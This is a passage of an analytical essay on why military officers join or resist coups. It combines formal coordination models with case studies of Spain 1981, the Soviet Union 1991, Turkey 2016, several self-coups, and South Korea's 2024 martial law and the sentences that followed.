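*p* > (*L* + *R* + *m*) / (*W* + *L* + *D* + *R*).

With all four stakes set at 1, an officer without the norm (*m* = 0) joins once he puts the chance of success above 50 per cent. With *m* = 1 the threshold is 75 per cent. With *m* = 2 it is 100 per cent, so he never joins.

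A moderate norm therefore gives way once success looks near certain. The officer with *m* = 1 refuses at 60 or 70 per cent and joins at 80, and a convincing broadcast is meant to raise his estimate that far. Singh similarly says in the interview that a norm will not bind officers severely unless it is as strong as a taboo. In the model, only a norm worth at least *W* + *D* holds at any odds. Plotters can raise that requirement by frightening people. If a reputation for shooting loyalists raises *D* from 1 to 3, the officer with *m* = 1 joins at 50 per cent.

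*When Coups Win*, a working paper (Capozza 2026), builds a formal theory around that kind of fear. In the theory, undecided officers hurry to join instead of waiting for others to take the risk, because the winners purge the losers. A reputation for savagery helps the plotters only up to a point, because purges also hurt the side that carries them out. Beyond that point, officers no longer find the junta worth joining, and in the extreme case the risk of a coup disappears because the state has become worthless.

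In the model, officers who are certain to refuse also make others less likely to join. Suppose that a coup succeeds if at least five of ten other commanders join, and that an officer gives each of them an even chance of joining. He then puts the chance of success at 62 per cent and, with no norm against coups, he joins. If he learns that two of the ten will refuse whatever happens, at least five of the remaining eight must join, so the chance falls to 36 per cent and he stays loyal. The other waverers can make the same calculation, so each of them becomes less likely to join, and the real chance of success falls further.

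Two people have changed the decision of a third, who doesn't share their principles, only because he knew what they believed. If they had kept their views to themselves, he would have gone on believing the figure was 62 per cent and joined the coup. A public oath does little to show who holds such principles, because the plotters have sworn it too. Other officers learn more from conduct that a plotter would be reluctant to imitate, such as refusing an improper order when doing so damages one's career.

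Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, analyse the same problem for a group instead of one officer. They assume that each potential participant gets a slightly inaccurate private impression of the regime's strength, and that a coup succeeds if a large enough share of them join. A participant gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails, while someone who stands aside neither gains nor loses. He joins if his estimated probability of success exceeds 1/(1 + *b*/*k*), the same threshold as in the formula above when *D*, *R* and *m* are all zero. As the private impressions become almost exact, the model predicts that the coup will succeed whenever the share needed is below *b*/(*b* + *k*), which is half if *b* equals *k*.

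Baker and colleagues' model does not include a norm. If a norm subtracts *m* from the payoff of joining, the same reasoning lowers the critical share to (*b* − *m*)/(*b* + *k*). With *b* and *k* at 1 and *m* at one half, a coup now succeeds only if it needs less than a quarter of the participants. So even a norm that every officer would drop if success were certain can do a good deal to keep success from looking certain. How far real people behave like this is doubtful. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to such models, and others in which people seemed to think only a few steps ahead about what everyone else would do.

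### Norms as a guide to what others will do

Besides making an officer reluctant to join a coup, the norm can affect his estimate of whether it will succeed, because he knows that other officers hold the norm too. Orbach mainly objects that Singh dismisses ideology, and the best example of its influence is from Tokyo in February 1936. Lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into the centre of the capital, assassinated political and military leaders, and waited for the rest of the army to join them. On the first day the army's senior leaders were divided, and some undecided officers began to think that the rebels would win.

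Then the emperor ordered the generals to put down the rising and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if they did not. He had no faction of his own and usually stayed out of government, but officers regarded his explicit word as final. Even a general who sympathised with the rebels could now be sure the others would obey. The soldiers deserted their officers over the next few days, and the ringleaders did not fight to the end.

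Orbach takes the case as evidence against Singh, but it seems instead to support the coordination account while showing where expectations can come from. Such expectations do not always protect lawful government. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, conspirators and loyalists both assumed that German soldiers would not follow the generals while he was alive, and the coup collapsed once it became clear that he had survived.

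### The coups that nobody attempts

All this evidence comes from coups that had already begun. Singh's definition, quoted in Anderson (2016), *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, requires an explicit action by part of the security forces and excludes conspiracies. If a colonel sounds out three friends, finds them appalled and drops the idea, the dataset does not record it. It also omits the far larger number of officers who never considered a coup. Norms could therefore be stopping most potential coups before they begin and still appear weak in the 471 cases they did not prevent.

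Singh's interviews have the same limitation, because they cover how officers chose sides in a country where coups had become a familiar way of changing the government. Anderson argues that such countries need a different analysis from those where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy, as in Chile in 1973. A Ghanaian major in the 1970s could reasonably expect his colleagues to go along with a coup that seemed to be winning, while a Canadian major would probably expect his colleagues to think the plotter was irrational.

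Success rates also don't measure how many coups norms prevent. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the number of attempts at about a dozen a year in the 1970s and four or five a year in the early 2010s, but Baker and colleagues note that the share of attempts that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Capozza's explanation is that plotters wait until the odds of success justify the risk of execution. If norms made armies harder to win over, plotters would have fewer such opportunities but would still act at about the same odds, so the number of attempts would fall while the success rate stayed near one half.

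Singh thinks it plausible that a norm against coups reduced the number of attempts after the Cold War. Attempts became rarer, particularly where the norm was stronger and donors were more likely to cut off money. Plotters who had once claimed openly that soldiers governed better now insisted that they had not carried out a coup and would soon restore democracy. But the norm he describes works largely through sanctions, so in the model's terms it may have lowered *W*, the value of winning, more than it raised *m*. Countries also grew richer over the same period, and wealth predicts fewer coups, though Singh says nobody has settled why. In October 2022, after six successful coups and three failed ones in twelve months, Singh judged in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* that the norm had weakened and would probably keep weakening.

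A country can go a long time without a coup even if its officers have no strong norm against one. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived its first dangerous period, all the officers know that it is fairly strong and that the others know this too. They may then never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects that nobody else will. Their obedience in this model depends on what they expect of one another rather than on loyalty to a constitution, so a public event that changes those expectations could end it.

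A mass protest can be such an event. Casper and Tyson's *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014) argues that members of the elite learn from a demonstration how many citizens are unhappy and, because it is public, each also knows that the others have seen it, so they react more strongly than the information alone would justify. Casper and Tyson found that protests raise the risk of a coup more in countries with free media, presumably because officers there can be surer that their colleagues have seen the protest too.

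## Why did the coups in Spain, the Soviet Union and Turkey fail?

Most of the officers Singh interviewed had served in Ghana, where coups often succeeded. Spain in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Turkey in 2016 had large professional armies, and the coups there failed within three days. The commanders who helped defeat them usually said afterwards that they had acted out of loyalty to the constitution, the people or the state. Their hour-by-hour actions often fit another explanation just as well.

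### Spain, 23 February 1981

Just over five years after the dictator Francisco Franco died, Spain's governing party was falling apart and armed groups were killing about a hundred people a year, many of them soldiers and police. Officers resented the legal Communist Party and the new regional governments. Muñoz Bolaños, in *La VII Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23F*, reconstructs the plot mainly from trial papers that a plotter's lawyer gave him. General Alfonso Armada, formerly King Juan Carlos's secretary, was to become prime minister of a coalition of nearly all the parties. To create the emergency this required, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, would seize parliament. Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch would occupy his own region, Valencia, and persuade the other regional commanders to do the same, while the Brunete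 armoured division took Madrid. Armada told Milans that the king approved, and Milans told the others.

That afternoon, before anything had happened in parliament, Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada told the Brunete's commanders that Milans would take charge of his region and that Armada would be at the royal palace. Joaquín Yusti, the division's artillery chief, testified that he and some others had doubts, according to ABC's *El general Yusti asegura que Pardo Zancada pidió ayuda desde el Congreso* (1982). But the division's commander, General José Juste, put the units on alert and let his staff draw up a list of targets, including radio stations and newspapers, where the units were to go and wait for orders.

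At 6.22 pm Tejero burst into the chamber with at least 200 Civil Guards while the deputies were voting on a new prime minister. His men fired shots, and the country heard them live on the radio. In testimony printed in Diario16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981), the king's secretary general, Sabino Fernández Campo, said he telephoned Juste to ask about the mood in the division. Juste asked whether Armada was at the palace. Fernández Campo told him that Armada was not there and was not expected. "Ah, that changes the situation," Juste replied. According to Yusti, once Juste knew that Armada was not at the palace, he recalled the units that had left, kept the rest in barracks, and met no disobedience. Lieutenant General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region, also held back units that were already moving.

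At about seven the king turned down Armada's offer to come to the palace and explain. At about eight he spoke to Milans, whose tanks were patrolling Valencia. Milans said he was at the king's command and was only keeping the peace. Tejero told Fernández Campo he took orders only from Milans, and hung up. At about nine Armada proposed going to parliament and offering himself as prime minister to avoid a massacre. The palace did not forbid it, but told him to go in a personal capacity and not to use the king's name. Armada arrived after midnight and showed Tejero a list of ministers that included Socialists and Communists. Tejero called it a botch and refused to let him into the chamber.

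Soldiers had meanwhile occupied the state broadcaster, but the head of the royal household persuaded their colonel to withdraw them. At 1.12 am the king appeared on television in uniform and declared his support for the constitution. Eight minutes later he sent Milans a message ordering him to withdraw his troops. It said that the king could no longer turn back after the broadcast, and that any coup would be "against the king". The broadcast had made the king's position common knowledge among the waiting commanders. Milans withdrew his troops before morning, and Tejero surrendered around midday. According to the newspaper editorial *Apoyo militar a la Constitución*, Milans also gave way because he knew a squadron of fighter aircraft was ready to fire on his forces.

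### Did the generals obey the king or the constitution?

Muñoz Bolaños reprints Quintana Lacaci's handwritten notes on where each regional commander had stood. Of the ten commanders other than Milans, Quintana Lacaci listed only three, including himself, as unconditionally loyal. Four were waiting to see what others did. For example, the commander in Galicia was "at bottom, legal" but would join if Burgos did. Two more kept saying that something had to be done. The tenth, in the Canary Islands, sided with the loyal commanders after learning that Armada wanted to be prime minister. He asked why it should be Armada and not another soldier, meaning himself.

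Those notes describe a coordination game more plainly than many of Singh's cases do. But the man who wrote them had strong reasons to appear steadier than his colleagues, and he can't have written the remark about Armada's ambition until fairly late that night.

In Valladolid, Lieutenant General Ángel Campano took a call from Milans, then shut himself in his office with his chief of staff and his legal officer, whose presence the law required for declaring a state of war. A cavalry regiment was preparing to take the city. The two officers, both colonels, objected, as did the military governor, Manuel María Mejías, a former teacher of the king's. Campano told the regiment to stay in barracks. He later said that he was no traitor and had worked closely with Mejías throughout, but Muñoz Bolaños finds that he kept encouraging both Milans and Armada that night. Muñoz Bolaños also describes the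 colonels as men prepared to obey any orders from above, so their objections may not have come from loyalty to the constitution.

Muñoz Bolaños, in *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, describes a similar case in Zaragoza, where Antonio Elícegui wanted to join but held back because his fellow commanders could not agree. He concludes from these cases that the coup failed because the army was divided, rather than because the king opposed it. He probably overstates the contrast. The king spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, and the Brunete division had already stopped after learning that Armada was neither at the palace nor expected there, so the palace was a good part of the reason the army was divided.

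Loyalty to the king is hard to separate from loyalty to the constitution, because the constitution of 1978 gives the king supreme command of the armed forces. An officer who obeyed him could honestly say that he was obeying the law. Admirers of Franco had a second reason to obey, since Franco had chosen Juan Carlos as his successor. Quintana Lacaci said afterwards that he would have sent troops out to defend legality if the king had asked him, which suggests that his defence of legality depended on the king's wishes. Juste alerted his division and then recalled it, and both times he seems to have been guided by what he believed the king wanted. If Armada had been at the palace when Juste asked, the same loyalty might well have led Juste to send the Brunete's tanks into the centre of Madrid.

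On 25 February 2026 the Spanish government released 153 documents on the coup. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that these are about a quarter of the material located so far and that the full trial record remains closed. The files support the view that the king opposed the coup. *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (Spain in English, 2026) reports that they confirm his order to keep Armada away from the palace, and that in one document the plotters blame themselves for leaving him free. The files also include an internal report naming six members of the intelligence service who knew of the plot or helped it. Javier Cercas, author of a well-known book on the coup, told El País (2026) that there is no great secret behind it.

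That goes a little far, because the files contain no transcript of the king's calls to the regional commanders, as Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) points out. Those calls are the best evidence of the commanders' motives. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) adds that several papers, including an hour-by-hour account of the night, are unsigned. Historians still depend on people's memories of the calls, and the king's own versions disagree. In a book of interviews in the 1990s, he said he had never had reason to doubt the generals. In his recent memoirs, Ara reports, he says that half of them favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. The later version fits Quintana Lacaci's list much better, although it also makes the king look more important.

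The king may have hesitated too. Muñoz Bolaños writes that the joint chiefs of staff drafted an announcement that they were taking power while the cabinet was captive, and that the king favoured it until Fernández Campo explained that it would make the army appear to control the country. The chiefs never issued the announcement, and a committee of junior ministers and senior civil servants ran the government overnight instead.

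### The Soviet Union, 19–21 August 1991

The Soviet plotters had less need to invoke anyone else's authority, because they already ran the ministries. On 18 August the KGB, the Soviet security service, cut the telephones at the Crimean villa where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. Shortly afterwards a delegation arrived and pressed him to declare a state of emergency. He refused, and the KGB kept him confined to the villa. Early next morning a State Committee on the State of Emergency announced that he was ill and that the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over. Its members included the prime minister, the interior minister, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and the KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov. They wanted to stop a treaty, due for signature on 20 August, that would have given much of the central government's power to the republics. Generals who received orders that morning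 got them from their lawful minister, and they had sworn an oath of unquestioning obedience.

Tanks entered Moscow on the 19th. Men from Alpha, the KGB's counter-terrorist unit, were waiting near the country house of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, but nobody ordered them to arrest him. He drove to the Russian parliament building, the White House, climbed on a tank and denounced the committee as unlawful. The committee controlled television, yet the evening news showed him on the tank. Viewers also saw Yanayev's hands shaking at a press conference. In Singh's account, successful plotters persuade everyone that the matter is settled, which the committee did very badly.

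Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, dealt with both sides. Earlier that month he had helped to prepare the emergency measures, and on the 19th he brought paratroopers into Moscow as Yazov ordered. But Yeltsin telephoned him that morning, and Grachev promised help. He sent his deputy, Alexander Lebed, to the White House with a battalion. Officially the paratroopers were there to guard the building, but the crowd outside believed they had changed sides. They left the next day on orders from above. Lebed later denied going over to Yeltsin and said he had only followed orders. His denial deserves some weight because the popular version made him a hero.

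On 20 August, generals and KGB officers met at the defence ministry to plan an attack on the White House for that night. Paratroopers and interior ministry troops would clear a path through a crowd of tens of thousands, and Alpha would break in with another KGB unit. Lebed had seen the barricades and warned that a great many people would die in an attack. Alpha's officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing large numbers of people, and they refused to do it. Their commander, Viktor Karpukhin, claimed that the refusal was his, but some of his subordinates remembered that it had come from them.

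Alpha had a recent reason to be reluctant. In January 1991 it had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Civilians and one of Alpha's own officers died, and Gorbachev denied having ordered the attack. The army had similar memories of Tbilisi, in Georgia, where about twenty people died when soldiers broke up a demonstration in 1989, and the army took the blame. An officer with that experience could refuse because he thought killing civilians was wrong, because he expected the politicians to abandon him afterwards, or both. There is little sign that Alpha's men saw their decision as a question of constitutional law.

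Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the air force, opposed the coup more openly than any other senior officer. He urged Yazov on the 20th to withdraw the troops and, according to later accounts, discussed with Grachev sending aircraft against the Kremlin if the attack went ahead. Shortly after midnight, three young men died when protesters blocked a column of armoured vehicles in an underpass. The units assigned to the attack stayed where they were. On the morning of the 21st, Shaposhnikov and the heads of the navy and the strategic missile forces told Yazov to pull the army out of Moscow, and he did.

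This account comes largely from men who benefited from it. Within days Shaposhnikov was defence minister and Grachev his first deputy, and prosecutors were questioning officers about which side they had been on. A general who had waited to see who would win therefore had good reason to say that he had been delaying the attack. Grachev's later conduct is also a reason not to read too much principle into his actions in 1991. In October 1993, as Yeltsin's defence minister, he had tanks shell the same White House during a struggle between president and parliament.

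Even so, the refusals matter. Alpha's officers refused an order while the committee still controlled the army, the police and the KGB, and they could have expected prison or worse if it had won. Calculation may explain Grachev's behavior, but it explains theirs less well, unless they were already confident that enough others would refuse.

### Turkey, 15 July 2016

The 2016 Turkish plotters needed a senior general to lend his name to the coup, as earlier plotters had. *Praetorian Army in Action* (Esen, 2020) reports that in 1960 the commander of the Third Army refused to join a coup by junior officers until he heard that Cemal Gürsel, the head of the land forces, was leading it. Gürsel had played no direct part, and the plotters had picked him as a figurehead to stop other generals from resisting. In 2016 the plotters wanted Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, for this role.

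An army pilot had warned the intelligence service that afternoon, and Akar ordered military aircraft to stay on the ground and armoured vehicles to stay in barracks. The plotters had meant to begin at three in the morning but now began in the evening, when people in Istanbul were still awake. At about nine Major General Mehmet Dişli went into Akar's office in Ankara and told him the operation had started. By Akar's account, he refused to lead it, and officers tied his hands, pulled a belt round his neck and flew him to the Akıncı air base outside the city. There they pressed him again to sign their declaration, and one of them offered to connect him with Fethullah Gülen, a preacher in the United States whose followers the Turkish government accuses of organising the coup. Dişli said he had been a prisoner himself. The officer Akar named denied offering the call, and Gülen denied any part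 in the coup.

At about 10 p.m., soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus and jets flew low over Ankara. An hour later the prime minister told a television channel by telephone that part of the army was acting outside the chain of command. Shortly after midnight, soldiers forced a state television presenter to read a statement that the armed forces had taken over. That might have been enough in 1960. But about ten minutes later President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private channel, CNN Türk, by video call on a presenter's phone, and told people to go out into the squares and airports. Mosques repeated the call over loudspeakers. Because the plotters had left the private channels and mobile networks running, people could now hear competing claims about who was winning.

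Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, also spoke out against the coup. By his own account, he had already told Erdoğan that he would be safe in the city. He then said on live television that the plotters were a small group and that the army did not support them. His statement carried more weight because a coup in Istanbul would have needed his headquarters to succeed. In Ankara, the special forces commander, Zekai Aksakallı, telephoned a sergeant major, Ömer Halisdemir, and ordered him to kill a brigadier general who was on his way to take over their headquarters. Halisdemir shot the general, and the general's men killed him.

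Erdoğan landed in Istanbul at about 3:20 a.m. By then crowds had surrounded soldiers at the airport, on the bridges and outside barracks, and police units were fighting the plotters in Istanbul and Ankara. The soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge surrendered soon after 6 a.m. About 250 people had died, not counting the plotters.

The crowds made the 2016 coup in Turkey harder to carry out and raised the chance that conscripts would stop obeying, but Esen's account of earlier attempts suggests that they may not have been what defeated it. The government that fell in 1960 had strong popular support, while İsmet İnönü's weaker government put down coups in 1962 and 1963 without mobilising the public. In 1962, 1963 and 2016, most of the senior commanders stayed with the government. Ülgül and Demir cite research which finds that armed rivals to the army make a coup less likely to succeed, though they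 do not deter attempts. The Turkish police played roughly that role in 2016.

Dündar and other commanders who stayed loyal cited the nation, the law and the chain of command. Many of them had learned at the academy to see themselves as guardians of a secular republic, and had little sympathy for Erdoğan's religious conservatism. Their loyalty that night could reflect either a norm of civilian control that had finally taken hold or dislike of the men they believed were behind the coup. According to Esen, officers with alleged ties to Gülen reached the top ranks under Erdoğan's party, and the government used them to neutralise its opponents. Secular officers who had watched colleagues lose their careers in this way had reason to oppose the coup regardless of any commitment to the constitution.

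The testimony from Turkey is less reliable than that from the other two cases. The government immediately carried out a huge purge of the officer corps, so an officer who admitted hesitating was likely to go to prison. The general staff counted 8,651 soldiers as involved, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces, but some were cadets and conscripts who said they thought they were on an exercise. No figure covers commanders who turned off their telephones and waited. Akar became defence minister in 2018, and Dündar rose to command the land forces. Neither Akar nor the head of intelligence appeared in person before parliament's inquiry, and the inquiry did not settle why they had not warned the president that afternoon.

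### Sorting the motives

After a coup has failed, everyone gains by professing loyalty to the constitution, and almost nobody gains by admitting that they acted out of jealousy or waited to see who would win. Such admissions are therefore more believable than claims of loyalty, which need support from what an officer did before the result was clear.

| Possible motive | Spain, 1981 | Soviet Union, 1991 | Turkey, 2016 | How far testimony can be trusted |
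|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional conviction | Possible in three regional commanders, but mixed with loyalty to the king | Little direct evidence; Shaposhnikov is the best candidate | Plausible for Dündar, who spoke early and in public | Least; every survivor had reason to claim it |
| Personal loyalty | Strong; Juste reversed his orders on learning that Armada was not with the king | Weak towards Gorbachev; Grachev had some tie to Yeltsin | Hard to separate from respect for the president's office | Fairly well in Spain, where actions support it; poorly in Turkey |
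| Rivalry | The Canaries commander wanted to know why Armada should lead | Distrust between the army, the KGB and the politicians after Vilnius and Tbilisi | Secular officers against alleged Gülenists | Fairly well when a colleague reports it, though he may be settling a score |
| Fear of bloodshed | Commanders did not want to fight one another | Strong in Alpha and in Lebed's warning | Weak among the plotters, who fired on crowds | Moderately; it sounds creditable, but Alpha took a real risk |
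| Expectation of failure | Strong; four commanders were waiting for others | Strong in Grachev, who kept in with both sides | Likely once Akar had refused and Dündar had spoken | Hardly anyone confesses to it, so the evidence is mostly timing |

Constitutional conviction is therefore the hardest of the five to establish, though it was not necessarily absent. Even the resisters who took the greatest risks usually had someone else's order to rely on. Juste had the palace, the colonels in Valladolid had the army staff in Madrid, and Halisdemir had his commander on the telephone. Alpha came closest to refusing without that support, although Yeltsin had by then declared himself commander of all forces on Russian soil. In each country, an officer who wanted to resist could find an elected president or a king telling him to.

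## What do soldiers do when the sitting leader orders the seizure?

The officers who resisted coups in Spain, the Soviet Union and Turkey could all point to a king or an elected president who wanted them to do so. In a self-coup, the sitting leader orders the seizure. The habit of obeying civilians, which makes officers reliable when a colonel plots a coup, then also makes them useful to a president who wants to close parliament.

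### An apolitical army in Tunisia

In July 2021 Kais Saied, Tunisia's elected president and a scholar of constitutional law, froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister. The army shut the parliament for him, and he later rewrote the constitution to enlarge his powers. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, the political scientist Sharan Grewal (2024) quotes a Tunisian general on the option of refusing: "To say 'no, this is unconstitutional' would have been intervention into the political arena." The general wondered whether such an intervention would have been acceptable, or any better for the country.

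Grewal argues that powerful armies with a history in politics are most likely to stage their own coups, while weaker, apolitical armies are most likely to help a president carry out his. Officers in an apolitical army have usually come to accept civilian control. They have also had little money or influence, so it takes little for a president to win them over. Before he moved against parliament, Saied made a military doctor minister of health, gave the army the lead in the response to covid-19 and promoted top officers to ranks that few had held before. These favours make the general's explanation harder to assess, because officers who benefited from obeying have a reason to describe their obedience as professionalism.

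The US State Department afterwards certified to Congress that the Tunisian armed forces were still apolitical and professional. That was accurate if professionalism means that soldiers obey the lawful head of government and keep their opinions private.

### Peru, Guatemala and Brazil

Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress and suspended the courts in April 1992 with the army's open support. Jorge Serrano tried to do the same in Guatemala in May 1993, and the army went along at first. Then the Constitutional Court declared his decrees void, business leaders and foreign governments turned against him, and the army withdrew its support. Serrano was out of office within about a week.

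Grewal takes Guatemala as evidence that officers in a politicised army have fewer qualms about refusing a president. Peru fits this argument less well, because its army was also highly politicised, having governed the country from 1968 to 1980, and it still backed Fujimori. It probably mattered more that most Peruvians approved of closing an unpopular Congress, and that Guatemala's officers had a ruling from the country's highest constitutional court on who was breaking the law.

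Grewal quotes political scientists who hold that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones. All seven of his own examples fit this claim. The leader succeeded in France in 1851, Peru in 1992 and Tunisia in 2021, where the army helped, and failed in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022, where it would not. But Grewal chose these examples to illustrate an argument, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. An army may also withhold support because the attempt is already failing. In Peru in 2022, Congress removed President Pedro Castillo within hours of his announcing that he would dissolve it.

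After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's October 2022 election, he presented the commanders of the three armed services with a plan to use emergency powers against the result, and they responded differently. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior of the air force refused. Baptista testified that Admiral Almir Garnier of the navy had offered Bolsonaro his troops, which Garnier denied. In September 2025, a panel of the Supreme Federal Court convicted Bolsonaro and Garnier of attempting a coup. All three commanders were career officers, so a professional career alone cannot explain why they differed. Principle may not fully explain it either, since Grewal cites reports that American pressure finally convinced the generals.

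### Seoul, 3 December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. His opponents controlled the National Assembly, and he claimed that opposition lawmakers were colluding with North Korean communists. The constitution allows martial law in war or a comparable emergency, and the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly demands it.

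There was no emergency, but Yoon had apparently tried to create one. In December 2026 the Seoul High Court found that he and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had sent drones over Pyongyang in autumn 2024 to provoke North Korea. According to OhmyNews' *Twenty-three Years for "Inducing North Korean Provocation"*, the judges reasoned that the two men needed something they could call a national emergency so that the public would accept martial law and the army would follow. If the judges are right, the planners did not think soldiers would obey on the president's word alone.

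Yoon and Kim had also prepared the commanders by meeting several times, often over dinner, with three generals who led commands near the capital, Yeo In-hyung of counterintelligence, Kwak Jong-keun of the special forces and Lee Jin-woo of capital defence. According to *"Martial Law Army Command" All Jailed* (Choi, 2026), Yeo wrote a memo that listed fourteen prominent people to arrest and places to hold them, and set out a plan to seize the election commission's servers. The day before the declaration, Lee wrote a note about sealing off the Assembly with a counter-terrorism unit.

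Kwak's special forces were the most active. Some flew to the Assembly by helicopter. Soldiers of the 707th Special Missions Group, under Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, broke windows to get in and shut off power to the building. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports Kim Hyun-tae's punishment for the raid. Park An-su, the army chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander that night, issued a decree banning all political activity and asked the police to close the Assembly. The police then turned everyone away, including lawmakers.

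Lawmakers broke through lines of armed soldiers and police, according to the Associated Press account published by WFTV, *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. At about 1 am, less than three hours after martial law began, 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to end it. The troops withdrew soon afterwards, and Yoon formally backed down about six hours after his announcement, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*.

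Yeo's men had arrested nobody. As the vote approached, he told them to seize three leading politicians first, and he had also sent people for the servers. OhmyNews' *Eighteen Years in Prison* reports that the trial court attributed the failure to soldiers who carried out their tasks passively and citizens who stood in their way. The judges said much the same of Lee's troops. None of the five commanders later convicted openly refused to take part, and lower-ranking soldiers resisted mostly by acting slowly. That was enough because the Assembly could respond legally within hours. If the president had not needed to fear a vote, their slowness would only have delayed the arrests until morning.

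People often cite the memory of past punishment as part of the explanation. In 1993 the government purged the army of former president Chun Doo-hwan's faction, and in 1996 a court condemned Chun for his 1979 coup and the 1980 massacre at Gwangju. The Dong-A Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) notes that Yoon heard his sentence in the same courtroom as Chun. A young officer at the Assembly may well have thought about what had happened to Chun's generals. But Yeo, who had served for 36 years, was already an officer when the court condemned Chun, and the memory did not stop him.

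### The colonel at the bridge

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a security group in Lee's command, became the best-known resister of the night. Segye Ilbo's *Colonel Cho Sung-hyun Goes to Trial After All* gives the prosecutors' account of his orders. The first of the command's battalions left for the Assembly at about 11.10 pm. At 11.17, on the chief of staff's instructions, Cho told units under him to take riot batons and go there too. At 12.43 am Lee told him that lawmakers had to be dragged out. Yoon gave Lee a similar order, to go into the chamber and carry the members out one by one.

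At 1.04 am, minutes after the vote, a major whose men had reached the northern end of Seogang Bridge asked Cho what their task was. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *"Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge"*, Cho said they had to drag out everyone inside the Assembly. About twenty minutes later, he told the major that the situation was strange, and that they probably should not go in and should wait nearby.

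Cho testified at the Constitutional Court that he had found the mission unclear and had asked Lee to reconsider it. The special counsel who first investigated martial law accepted that Cho had stalled and then refused the order, and the defence ministry decorated him in September 2025. In August 2026 a second special counsel charged him with insurrection, alleging that he had cooperated until the Assembly voted and then changed sides. Investigators reportedly have a recording of him telling a caller, presumably Lee, that he will continue the operation. His side says he thought the deployment was a surprise counter-terrorism drill and kept the men at the bridge to avoid carrying out the order.

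The timing fits an officer who had worked out which side was losing, as in Singh's coordination game, equally as well as one who had doubted the order for an hour and learned from the vote that he was right. Soldiers could learn from the Assembly's vote both what the law required and who was likely to win, so an officer's conduct after one o'clock does not show which one moved him. His conduct before then is better evidence, though in Cho's case it is mixed.

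### The sentences

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. His lawyers had argued that the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts had crippled the government. The judges held that these were motives and could not make his purpose lawful, just as wanting to read the Bible does not justify stealing a candle. They considered his sending of soldiers to the National Assembly the core of the case. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years.

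On 21 September the same court sentenced five commanders. The table, drawn from the accounts by Choi and OhmyNews, shows what the judges counted for and against each man.

| Commander | Main findings | In his favour | Years (years sought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | Planned arrests for months, ordered them, lied under oath | Nothing | 18 (30) |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence | Sent troops to the Assembly and passed on the order to drag lawmakers out | Told his troops to go unarmed, and they used no force | 15 (30) |
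| Moon Sang-ho, defence intelligence | Sent troops to seize election servers and staff | Did not lead the plan, and his men arrested nobody | 12 (20) |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | Issued the decree and asked police to close the Assembly | Took no part in the planning and forbade tasers and blank rounds | 10 (25) |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces | Led the effort to stop the vote | Confessed early and testified consistently | 9 (20) |

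Kwak's case is the hardest to classify as either participation or resistance. Within days of the failed attempt, he said publicly that he had been ordered to pull lawmakers out of the Assembly and had resisted. His testimony then helped to remove Yoon from office. But the judges found that he had learned the purpose of martial law at the dinners, knew it was unlawful, sent his soldiers in anyway, and did more than any of the others to stop the vote. Both accounts could be true, since he could have resisted one order late in the night after carrying out several others. The judges reduced his sentence for what he said afterwards, as the law on insurrection cases requires, but they did not list resisting an order as a mitigating factor.

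Of the five, Park, the chief of staff, most resembled the Tunisian general. He had no part in the plot, was appointed that night and said that his superiors had forced him to act. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Heavy Sentences for Military Command* that the court answered that even if the minister had mentioned charges of insubordination, Park knew there was no war or comparable emergency and could have advised the president against it. Grewal's theory fits the other four less well. Yeo, Kwak and Lee had met the president several times beforehand, Moon had plotted with the defence minister, and the court found that they had given up the army's neutrality to serve one political side. On the court's findings, an apolitical upbringing does not explain why they obeyed. Yoon and Kim seem to have relied on commanders they had drawn in beforehand.

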